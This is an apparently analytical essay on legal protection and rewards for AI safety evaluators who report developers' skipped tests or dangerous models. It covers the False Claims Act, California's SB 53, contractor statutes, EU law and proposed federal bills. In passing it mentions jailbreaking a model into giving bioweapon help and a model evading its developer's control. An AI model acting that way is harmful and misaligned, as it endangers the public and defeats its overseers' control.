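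Employees would probably keep the Act's protection against retaliation, since an employee who sues over her own dismissal isn't exercising executive power. State false claims acts would also survive, because Article II limits only the federal government. An evaluator whose employer had lied to a state university about a model might still be able to sue on the state's behalf, but she couldn't recover federal money that way. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Internal Revenue Service could keep paying for tips, and Congress could create a similar programme for fraud in federal contracts.

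Such a programme might still recover much of the money that qui tam suits recover now, because most of it has come from suits that the government took over or otherwise pursued. An AI safety case might do worse than average under it, because the Justice Department has little experience with misuse tests and could easily set aside a complicated complaint about one. At present, an evaluator can continue her suit if the department is uninterested, but not if it wants the suit to end.

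## Protection against dismissal and other retaliation

An evaluator who reports a skipped test may lose her job years before any court considers her qui tam suit. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. To be protected, she needs a law that covers both her kind of job and what she reported. More of these laws protect someone who reports a false bill than someone who warns that a model is dangerous.

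### What the False Claims Act protects

The False Claims Act's retaliation provision, 31 U.S.C. § 3730(h), covers employees, contractors and agents. To win, a worker must show that she did something the Act protects, that her employer knew about it, and that the employer punished her because of it. Punishment includes demotion, suspension, threats and harassment as well as dismissal.

The False Claims Act protects employees who take lawful steps towards a qui tam suit or make "other efforts to stop" a violation, so a complaint to a manager can be enough. The employee doesn't have to win or even file a qui tam suit. David Grant, a technician who worked on military aircraft engines for United Airlines, alleged that the company was certifying repairs it hadn't done properly. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit rejected his fraud claims because he hadn't connected the repairs to a request for payment,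 but it let his retaliation claim continue. For that claim, he only had to reasonably believe that the company was violating the Act or soon would. An evaluator at an AI developer who has never seen an invoice could likewise have a retaliation claim, even if she can't connect a safety violation to a request for payment.

Whether the False Claims Act protects an evaluator from retaliation depends heavily on what she writes to her manager, as Brook Jackson's failed retaliation claim showed. The Act may not protect her if she writes, "This model is dangerous and we shouldn't release it," because selling a dangerous model isn't in itself a false claim. But if she writes, "We are billing the agency for tests we did not run," she has described a false claim, and she doesn't need to name the statute.

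Some judges read technical complaints more generously. Sylvia Singletary, a veterinarian responsible for Howard University's laboratory animals, complained that their rooms were dangerously hot. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit let her retaliation claim go ahead because the university had to follow animal-welfare rules to receive federal research grants, and she had warned that it was breaking them. An evaluator whose employer must run certain tests under a federal contract could make a similar argument.

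### People whose job is to report problems

Singletary faced a difficulty that most safety evaluators would share. A retaliation claim requires that the employer knew the worker was trying to stop fraud, and if her job is to find faults, her manager can say he thought she was just doing her job. In 1996 the Tenth Circuit ruled against the clinical director of a mental health programme who had repeatedly told her superiors that it was breaking Medicaid's rules. Monitoring compliance was among her duties, so the court didn't think her reports had put the company on notice that she was doing more than her job.

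Congress added the words "other efforts to stop" in 2009, and some courts have since required less of such employees. Others still look for a sign that the employee went beyond her ordinary duties. Singletary had gone over her superiors' heads to report the problem to the National Institutes of Health, and that helped show the university that her report wasn't routine.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls reports that employees make as part of their jobs "duty speech" and recommends that AI whistleblower laws protect them explicitly. Evaluators regularly record alarming findings about models, so a developer could argue that an evaluator's email about a skipped test was just routine work.

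An evaluator can make that argument harder to make by writing to the company's compliance office as well as her manager. Refusing to sign the false report may also count as an effort to stop the fraud.

### Proving the reason, and what she can recover

Several appeals courts, including the Third and Fifth Circuits, require a worker suing under the False Claims Act to prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't complained. If her manager resented the complaint but would have cut her job anyway to save money, she loses. Useful evidence includes good performance reviews from before the complaint, a dismissal soon after it, and colleagues who did the same work and kept their jobs.

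*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute that shows how hard it can be to establish why an employee was dismissed. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing looks suspicious, but it isn't enough to establish which account is right.

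A worker who wins is entitled to her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation for special damages, including her legal costs. She has three years to sue. If reinstatement is impractical, judges can award future pay instead. Reinstatement may often be impractical for evaluators, because a developer could technically reinstate someone while keeping her away from the models she used to test.

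Contractors formally have the same remedies, but the Act forbids discrimination in "the terms and conditions of employment", a phrase that fits an individual consultant better than a testing firm. If the developer retaliated by cutting off the firm's access to its models, the firm's claim would be doubtful.

Courts also disagree about whether the Act covers retaliation against former employees. Debbi Potts, a former campus director at a for-profit college, had accepted $7,000 on leaving and promised not to disparage the college. She later complained to its accreditor, and the college sued her. In 2018 the Tenth Circuit held that the Act didn't protect her because it covers only retaliation during employment. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in 2021, in the case of a doctor who said his former hospital had blacklisted him.

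### When the developer is a federal contractor

Two less familiar statutes protect reports of fraud and some reports of danger. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers employees of most civilian agencies' contractors, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Both also cover employees of subcontractors and federal grantees. They protect an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is evidence of either a serious abuse connected with the contract or grant, such as gross waste or a violation of law, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

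The evaluator in the invented case works for a company with a $12 million federal contract, so she would probably be protected if she reported that its model was dangerous, even if the contract had never mentioned a misuse test. Neither statute requires her to have worked on the contract. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine an employee who tells the government in confidence that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, and they doubt that she would have any legal recourse if her employer dismissed her. That seems too pessimistic if her employer is a federal contractor, as several frontier developers are.

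The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and judges have interpreted it for decades. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making parks and parkways less safe, and the government dismissed her. In 2010 the Federal Circuit held that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, and she got her job back the following year.

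A general fear that AI might one day escape human control would probably fail this test. An evaluator would be much more likely to pass it by reporting that a named version of a model gave working attack instructions in 30 of 200 attempts and that the company planned to release it on Tuesday.

The contractor statutes also have limits that could leave an evaluator unprotected. They protect reports only to certain people, including members of Congress, inspectors general, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, and company managers responsible for dealing with misconduct, but not the press. They don't apply to elements of the intelligence community. It's uncertain whether a company counts as a contractor if its only federal business is an "other transaction" agreement with the Defense Department.

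A worker starts by complaining to the agency's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate. She can go to court if the agency refuses relief or hasn't decided within 210 days of her complaint. She need only show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, a lighter burden than under the False Claims Act. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She doesn't get the double back pay available under the False Claims Act, so an evaluator who has reported both a false bill and a danger might want to use both laws.

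Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on November 20, 2026, complicated employees' reports to Congress. It requires federal contractors to tell the White House "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold privileged information. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts. The order doesn't mention employees, and the National Law Review concludes that it leaves their right to report to Congress intact. But a manager might still punish an evaluator for talking to a Senate committee, in the mistaken belief that the order requires it.

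Congress has been considering stronger protection for contractors' staff in S. 4631, Senator Gary Peters's Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. *Floor Remarks by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* describes the proposal of that name as giving people who work for contractors and grantees the kind of protection that federal employees have. The House scheduled the bill for November 30, 2026, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026).

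The House postponed that day's vote after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Little time remained to pass the bill. The National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) describes a three-week work period after Thanksgiving that would conclude the current Congress, and any bill that hasn't passed by the end of a Congress lapses. The House was also considering an amended version, so the Senate would have to approve the changes.

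### California's general whistleblower law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where whistleblower protection doesn't depend on whether the employer receives government money. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California Labor Code section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for these developers' employees. It covers anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation, whether she reports to a government agency, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

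The statute protects an employee "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so it largely protects evaluators whose job is to report safety problems. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. An employee must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Under an amendment, SB 497, courts presume retaliation if the employer punishes her within 90 days of the report, but the employer can rebut this presumption.

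In the invented case, the evaluator reports that her employer lied to a federal agency to get paid. That is a suspected violation of federal law, so in California she would have a strong claim even without the False Claims Act. She would struggle to win if she had reported only that the model was dangerous, because section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon after a little jailbreaking (tricking it past its safeguards). If the company releases it anyway without breaking any law, the section doesn't protect an employee who warns the government.

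### What SB 53 adds

California passed SB 53 in 2025 partly to fill this gap. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another such employee who can investigate or fix the problem.

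The law protects only people whose job is to report problems, who usually have difficulty getting whistleblower protection. A safety evaluator at a frontier developer who reports a false test log is almost certainly covered. An engineer who finds the same log while repairing a server may not be, though section 1102.5 would still protect her if she reported a violation of law.

SB 53 also excludes outside contractors. The bill originally covered them, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but the version California enacted refers only to employees. It therefore does not protect a tester at an independent firm, even if she does the same work as someone on the developer's staff. Someone the developer calls a contractor might still argue that she is legally an employee, since California's test for employee status is fairly strict on companies.

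The law protects two kinds of report. The first concerns a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or through the model evading its developer's control. Help with conventional explosives is not one of them.

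The second kind of report is that the developer has broken SB 53's own rules. The evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe this, but she doesn't have to show a danger of that size. Suppose the developer in the example had promised the misuse test in its published safety framework. By skipping the test, it may have broken its duty to follow the framework. If it also published a false statement about the result, that may be a second violation.

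SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop these reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and inform their directors of reports every quarter. An employee who sues can ask a judge for an injunction to protect her while the case continues, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins. The law doesn't provide for double back pay.

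Congress could override some of these protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. Trahan's office says the legislation would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The June draft also included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. If Congress displaced SB 53's employee provisions, the federal replacement's value to evaluators would depend on whether it covered at least the same people and reports.

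### New York, Europe and investors

New York protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Its statute applies whether or not reporting is part of the job and covers many individual contractors. Illinois has a similar standard for employees. An evaluator's protection can therefore depend on where she works. Someone in a developer's New York office could warn a regulator, with protection, about a danger below SB 53's threshold, while a colleague in San Francisco who sent the same warning would have to find a violation of law or rely on the federal contractor statutes.

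Since August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects a much wider group than most American laws do, including contractors, their staff, shareholders, volunteers and people who help a whistleblower. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

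The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. The person needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act or another EU law that the directive covers, so not every report of dangerous AI is protected. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so an evaluator in Paris who knew that her employer had invented its test results would have a strong basis for a report. A colleague in California might have great difficulty enforcing the directive against an employer there.

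Evaluators can also be protected when they report that a company misled its investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud. If Google told shareholders that it had tested every model for misuse when it hadn't, an employee who reported this might be protected. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the same protection extends to employees of a public company's contractors, which might help some outside testers. Reporting an internal safety problem probably wouldn't be protected under the Act if the company had told investors nothing false or misleading about it.

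### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Senator Grassley's bill in the U.S. Senate, would create one federal rule for AI workers without requiring any connection to government money or investors. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement, Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to act.

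The bill protects workers who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers need only reasonably believe that they are reporting one of these.

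This would protect the evaluator in the invented case whichever memo she wrote. Lying to an agency about a misuse test breaks federal law. If the developer hadn't lied but was about to release a model it knew to be dangerous, she could report its failure to respond to the danger. Bullock and Arnold consider this second protection the bill's most important feature, since the law often lags far behind new technology.

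A worker would complain first to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees. The bill uses the contributing-factor standard. In a 2024 Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Supreme Court held that this standard doesn't require proof that the employer meant to retaliate. According to Legal 500, the bill offers no reward.

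The bill gives workers up to six years to go to court, but its rules for the first complaint come from an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days. An evaluator who spent four months looking for a new job before seeing a lawyer might miss the first deadline and lose the chance to sue under the bill, a problem Congress could fix by adding one sentence.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the idea's best chance of a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but failed.

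The separate bill is before the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. In a letter to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, 22 groups urged him to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Cassidy lost his primary and leaves the Senate in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. If neither the bill nor the amendment becomes law before then, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal.

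### What supporters want to change

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose many amendments. They want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond", because a developer could point to any response, however feeble, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. They also argue that a worker would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate. This is a little overstated, since she would need only a reasonable belief about each. But nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response to a dangerous model, so she would still be taking a risk by reporting.

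The gap for outside testers is more serious. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would protect a tester at an independent firm from retaliation by that firm but not by the developer whose model she tests. The developer could demand that the firm take her off the project. Many such testers work under partnerships in which the developer doesn't pay the firm. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and bar developers from retaliating through a tester's employer.

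Their other proposals include:

- protection for people who report breaches of state AI laws
- a presumption of retaliation when punishment comes within 90 days, as in California
- fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation
- prison sentences for managers who deliberately retaliate
- temporary permission to stay in the United States for workers whose visas depend on the employer they reported

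The visa proposal addresses the risk that a foreign evaluator who loses her job may have to leave the country before her case is decided. If she won back pay two years later, it wouldn't undo her departure.

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who co-wrote that proposal, advise against it in a guide published the same month because they consider such protection unprecedented in the United States. Chambers's case suggests there is a precedent, at least for federal employees, since she had spoken to a newspaper. But working attack instructions are more dangerous in a newspaper than in an inspector general's office, so I think a narrow rule that didn't protect the disclosure of dangerous technical details would be easier to defend.

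### The case against a broad law

Bullock and Arnold found very little vocal opposition to the bill in June 2025. They noted that even critics of AI regulation had spoken well of California's whistleblower proposal, probably because a company can comply simply by not retaliating. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a competitor's secrets by hiring away its employees. Public reports about a dangerous capability might also help other people reproduce it.

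Grassley's bill limits these risks by protecting reports only to officials and to people inside the company. But it defines an AI violation very broadly, to include any breach of federal law "committed during" the use of AI, and it applies to almost every business. A shop that underpaid its staff while using a chatbot to plan their shifts might be committing an AI violation. An opponent could reasonably ask for a law aimed at companies that build powerful models.

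Some of the proposed amendments would also make it harder to dismiss an employee for poor performance. Under a 90-day presumption of retaliation, a worker who expected to be dismissed could report a vague danger a week beforehand, and the company would have to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal. The requirement of a reasonable belief would defeat the worst of these claims, but the company might have to spend a lot of money before a judge ruled in its favor.

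### Equity and promises not to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without having reported any fraud. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, so he had to choose between vested equity worth nearly $2 million and his freedom to criticise the company. He refused to sign. When the terms became public that May, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

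Such an agreement deters people even if a court would refuse to enforce it. An evaluator can't know what the court will do, and if she guesses wrong she may lose most of her savings. Private companies can also control when employees sell their shares, so she may have to wait years to sell hers, which gives her former employer some power over her long after she has left.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", in a passage that Bullock and Arnold quote. Some of the group's lawyers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it, and this rule can make part of a confidentiality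 agreement unlawful before anyone reports a violation.

Grassley's bill would bar employers from using contracts to remove the rights it creates, and from forcing employees into arbitration before they seek relief. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also ban agreements that could discourage a protected report, since people who don't know their rights may stay silent. Neither version of the ban would have fully solved Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill as introduced protects only warnings to officials and to people inside the company.

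Equity also affects how much an employee can recover after a dismissal. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An engineer on that pay who is out of work for a year and wins double back pay would receive between $479,000 and $624,000 if the court counts only her cash salary, or $1.114 million if it also counts her equity. If only cash counts, the doubling would roughly replace the equity she lost that year.

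Courts haven't settled how to value unvested shares in a company that might later be worth ten times as much or nothing. Gitau and colleagues propose defining back pay to include equity. The parties would still argue over the valuation, but a dismissed employee would know that the court had to count her shares.

### Which law protects whom

The table compares two reports an evaluator might make. One is that the developer billed an agency after lying about a test, and the other is that the developer's model is dangerous, although the developer has broken no law. The table assumes that the evaluator makes the report to an official or manager whom the law recognises as a recipient.

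| Law | Evaluator on the developer's staff | Tester employed by an outside firm | False billing | Lawful danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Yes | Against her own firm; doubtful against the developer | Yes | No |
| Federal contractor statutes | If the developer has a federal contract, subcontract or grant | If her firm has one | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | If the developer is publicly traded | Sometimes, if the developer is publicly traded | If it also misled investors | If it misled investors about the danger |
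| California section 1102.5 | Yes, in California | Against her own firm | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she works on critical safety risks | No | If it also broke SB 53 | If the risk is catastrophic |
| New York's whistleblower law | Yes, in New York | Doubtful, because the report isn't about her own employer | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in the EU | If it also broke a relevant EU law | No |
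| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Against her own firm | Yes | Yes, if the response was inadequate |

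## Allowing such suits where no government money is involved

Suppose the developer in the invented case sells its model only to businesses. It promises in its published safety framework to run the misuse test on every version, skips the test for one version, and reports in the system card that the model passed. If the test concerned catastrophic risks, the developer has probably broken California's SB 53 twice, but only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. The evaluator can report the breach without losing her legal protection, but she can't sue over the skipped test herself, even if the attorney general does nothing.

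A legislature could give her that right, but it would have to let a private person collect a penalty for a broken safety rule even when the government had lost no money. American legislatures have tried similar laws, with mixed results.

### Insurance fraud, gag clauses and toxic chemicals

California's Insurance Frauds Prevention Act lets any interested person sue over fraudulent claims on private insurance. The defendant owes $5,000 to $10,000 for each fraudulent claim, plus up to three times the amount claimed. The person suing files under seal, much as under the False Claims Act, and gets 30 to 40 percent of the proceeds if a prosecutor or the state's insurance commissioner takes over the case, or 40 to 50 percent if neither does. In 2018 the commissioner took over a suit by a nurse, Lazaro Suarez, who accused the drug company AbbVie of giving doctors kickbacks to prescribe its arthritis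 drug Humira. Two years later AbbVie agreed to pay $24 million.

A qui tam law can therefore work when the victims are private companies. But insurance fraud still involves a bill, and the penalty grows with the bill, whereas a skipped misuse test may not have cost anyone a particular sum. (The Act might already apply to a developer that claimed on a private insurance policy after an accident and lied to the insurer about its testing.)

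Since 2004, California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) has let employees sue for civil penalties over breaches of the state's Labor Code, whether or not anyone billed the government. The state takes 65 percent of the penalties and the affected employees share the rest. Under reforms passed in 2024, employees generally must have personally suffered each violation they sue over.

PAGA covers only the Labor Code. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) adds its employee protections to that code, but it puts the duties to publish and follow a framework in the Business and Professions Code. An evaluator therefore couldn't use PAGA over a skipped test. She probably could if her employer made her sign an unlawful gag clause, although no court appears to have ruled on this.

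Even the gag-clause suit wouldn't be worth much to her. If the clause bound 300 evaluators for a year of fortnightly pay periods, PAGA's standard penalty of $100 per employee per pay period would come to $780,000. The evaluators' share would be $273,000, or $910 each.

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, may be the closest existing model for private enforcement of a safety law. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue a business that fails to warn, even if the chemical has not hurt them, and keep a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day. Private plaintiffs settle hundreds of these cases a year, and most of the money goes to legal fees. Some manufacturers have removed dangerous chemicals because of the law, but businesses have also put warnings on so many things that people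 ignore them. AI developers might likewise respond to private suits by adding disclaimers instead of running tests.

### The rush of false-marking suits

Manufacturers often print patent numbers on their products, which discourages competitors from copying them. Federal law prohibits printing a number falsely. Orrick's *Federal Circuit Confirms Broad Standing Rule for False Patent Marking Claims* (2010) describes the law at the time, which set a fine of up to $500 per falsely marked article and let "any person" sue. The government received half of the recovery, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Rules in Favor of Broad Standing*.

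Few people had bothered to sue, because courts had often treated a whole production run as one offence. That changed in December 2009 with a case about stilts for construction workers. Forest Group had kept marking its stilts with a patent number after another court had ruled that the patent didn't cover them. The trial judge treated this as a single offence and fined the company $500. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that the law required a fine for each stilt, though each fine could be small. The judges accepted that strangers might now make a business of suing over labels, since Congress had invited anyone to sue.

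Forest Group owed only $6,840, at $180 for each of 38 stilts. The ruling mattered much more to companies that sold millions of items. Matthew Pequignot, a patent lawyer, had already sued Solo Cup over expired patent numbers on more than 21 billion cup lids. At $500 a lid, the fine would have been over $10 trillion, with half going to the government. Solo Cup won in the Federal Circuit in 2010 because it hadn't intended to deceive anyone.

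Foley & Lardner, another law firm, put the number of new false-marking cases at several hundred within a year, and Morgan Lewis' *Standing Delivered* (2010) called them an "avalanche". In 2011 Congress took away the public's right to sue for the fine, which only the government can now seek. A private company can recover compensation only if the false marking has harmed it as a competitor. Congress also made it lawful to leave an expired patent's number on a product it once covered, and applied the changes to pending suits.

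The false-marking plaintiffs contributed very little, since most of them needed only to read a label and look up when the patent had expired, much as data miners rely on public spending records. An evaluator who reveals a skipped test gives the government information it couldn't have found in public records.

The other lesson is about how to count violations. If a safety law fined a developer $500 for every user who received a model with a false system card, the fine for ten million users would be $5 billion. A fine for each untested version would be much easier to defend.

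### Whether a relator could sue in federal court

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which normally means the defendant has injured her in some concrete way. In 1998 the Supreme Court dismissed an environmental group's suit against a Chicago steel company that had filed its reports on hazardous chemicals years late. The penalties would have gone to the Treasury, so they couldn't have repaired any harm to the group. A group suing over a late AI safety report would have the same problem.

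Relators avoid this problem because of a decision the Court made two years later. Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for a Vermont environmental agency, accused the agency of exaggerating its employees' hours to get federal grants. Scalia (2000), in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*, held that Stevens's hope of a reward didn't give him standing, since someone who had bet on the case would have a similar interest in the result. But the government had lost money, and vLex's *Supreme Court Preserves Role For Whistleblowers* explains that Scalia treated the False Claims Act as assigning part of the government's claim to the relator. A person who receives a claim by assignment can sue over the original owner's injury. (Stevens still lost, because the Court also held that the Act doesn't let relators sue a state.)

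The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) later applied the same principle to companies that collected money for payphone operators. The companies could sue over the operators' losses even though they had to give the operators whatever they won.

It is less clear what the government could assign if it had lost no money. Scalia mentioned two injuries to the United States, the lost money and the breach of its laws. But Ginsburg (2000), in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*, described the relator as receiving a portion of the government's claim "for damages", and the government suffers no damages when a developer with no federal customers skips a safety test.

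The Federal Circuit considered this problem in 2010, in a suit by Raymond Stauffer, another patent lawyer, against Brooks Brothers over bow ties still marked with the numbers of patents that had expired in the 1950s. According to Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein's *'ANY' Person Has Standing for False Marking Claim in Use*, the court held that a breach of the false-marking law "inherently constitutes an injury to the United States". Congress could therefore assign that injury to Stauffer even though the bow ties had cost the Treasury nothing. The informer laws of 1790 support this view, because an unfiled census return didn't cost the government a particular sum either.

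A developer would probably cite the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in a case against TransUnion, a company that had wrongly flagged people in its credit files as possible terrorists. The Court held that more than 6,000 of them couldn't sue because TransUnion hadn't sent their files to anyone, even if it had prepared the files illegally. The majority didn't want Congress to let unharmed people police a company's compliance. Supporters of a new law could answer that none of those people was suing on the government's behalf. They would probably have the better argument, particularly if the statute made the penalty the government's property and expressly assigned the employee a share. But the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question, and the best precedent concerns a right that Congress has since abolished.

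A state could avoid most of this uncertainty, because federal standing rules don't bind state courts and the constitutional objections based on the President's powers don't apply to state laws. California could amend SB 53 to let evaluators sue in its own courts, unless Congress overrode that part of the law first.

### Paying for information instead

A legislature could also pay evaluators for tips. Standing wouldn't matter then, because the tipster never sues. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The government doesn't need to have lost anything, and the victims are usually investors.

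An evaluator's chance of an award would depend heavily on how many people the agency had to read tips. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. An ordinary tipster's odds were better than these figures suggest, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Awards also usually relate to tips from earlier years. But the paper cites criticism that only 30 to 50 employees sift all the tips. An AI agency with a smaller staff could easily overlook a technical complaint about a test log.

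The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. According to Congress.wiki's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected would go into a fund for awards and administration. The bill would be a useful precedent for AI safety because chip smuggling may cost the Treasury nothing. It would also be easier to administer than a similar law for AI safety, since investigators can trace a shipment of chips but may not be able to tell whether a developer ran a safety test properly.

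Ethan Beri of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND make the most developed proposal for AI. They want a dedicated office that would take anonymous tips about breaches of AI rules, advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a breach, and pay for useful information. They would set the award above the SEC's 10 to 30 percent unless the sanctions were very large, because an evaluator may be giving up an unusually well-paid career in a close-knit industry. They don't propose a right to sue if the office ignores a tip.

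Other proposals give rewards less attention. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for a regulator that would approve frontier models before release, includes rewards among its measures to encourage employees to report violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see whistleblower programmes as one way for countries to check that others are keeping an AI agreement. They consider such programmes simple and almost ready to use, but question how well they would work if only a few loyal people knew about a violation.

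National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) says an effective law should ensure that complaints are "welcomed and rewarded", but its list of seven essential provisions contains no award. The article's model is a tax law that protects people who report tax fraud. The same section of the tax code also pays some of them 15 to 30 percent of what the government collects, but the article omits this, as does Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Asking only for protection may make a bill easier to pass, since one that could make an employee rich would attract more opposition.

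The most radical proposal, from the website Extinction Bounties, would pay anyone who exposed reckless AI development out of a fine covered by the developer's insurance. *The Catches*, published on the site, acknowledges that these "fine-insured bounties" could lead to collusion and false accusations and discourage innovation. Collusion is a serious flaw if the informant receives the whole fine, because a developer could have a friendly employee report it and return the money, so breaking the rule would cost it almost nothing.

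### Whether rewards bring employees forward

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Qui tam awards are often available in health care because the government pays so many of the bills.

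That is a large difference, but health care differs from other industries in many ways besides its awards, and supplied only a small part of the sample. The study also covers only frauds that somebody discovered. If awards led employees to reveal frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, they might be more useful than the percentages indicate. The economists found no sign that awards had produced more frivolous suits. They also found that 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

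Beri and Baker looked more closely at fewer people. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. Where the sources didn't settle a point, the researchers gave a range.

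| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---:|
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Worked for the organisation they accused | At least 90% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Damaged their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

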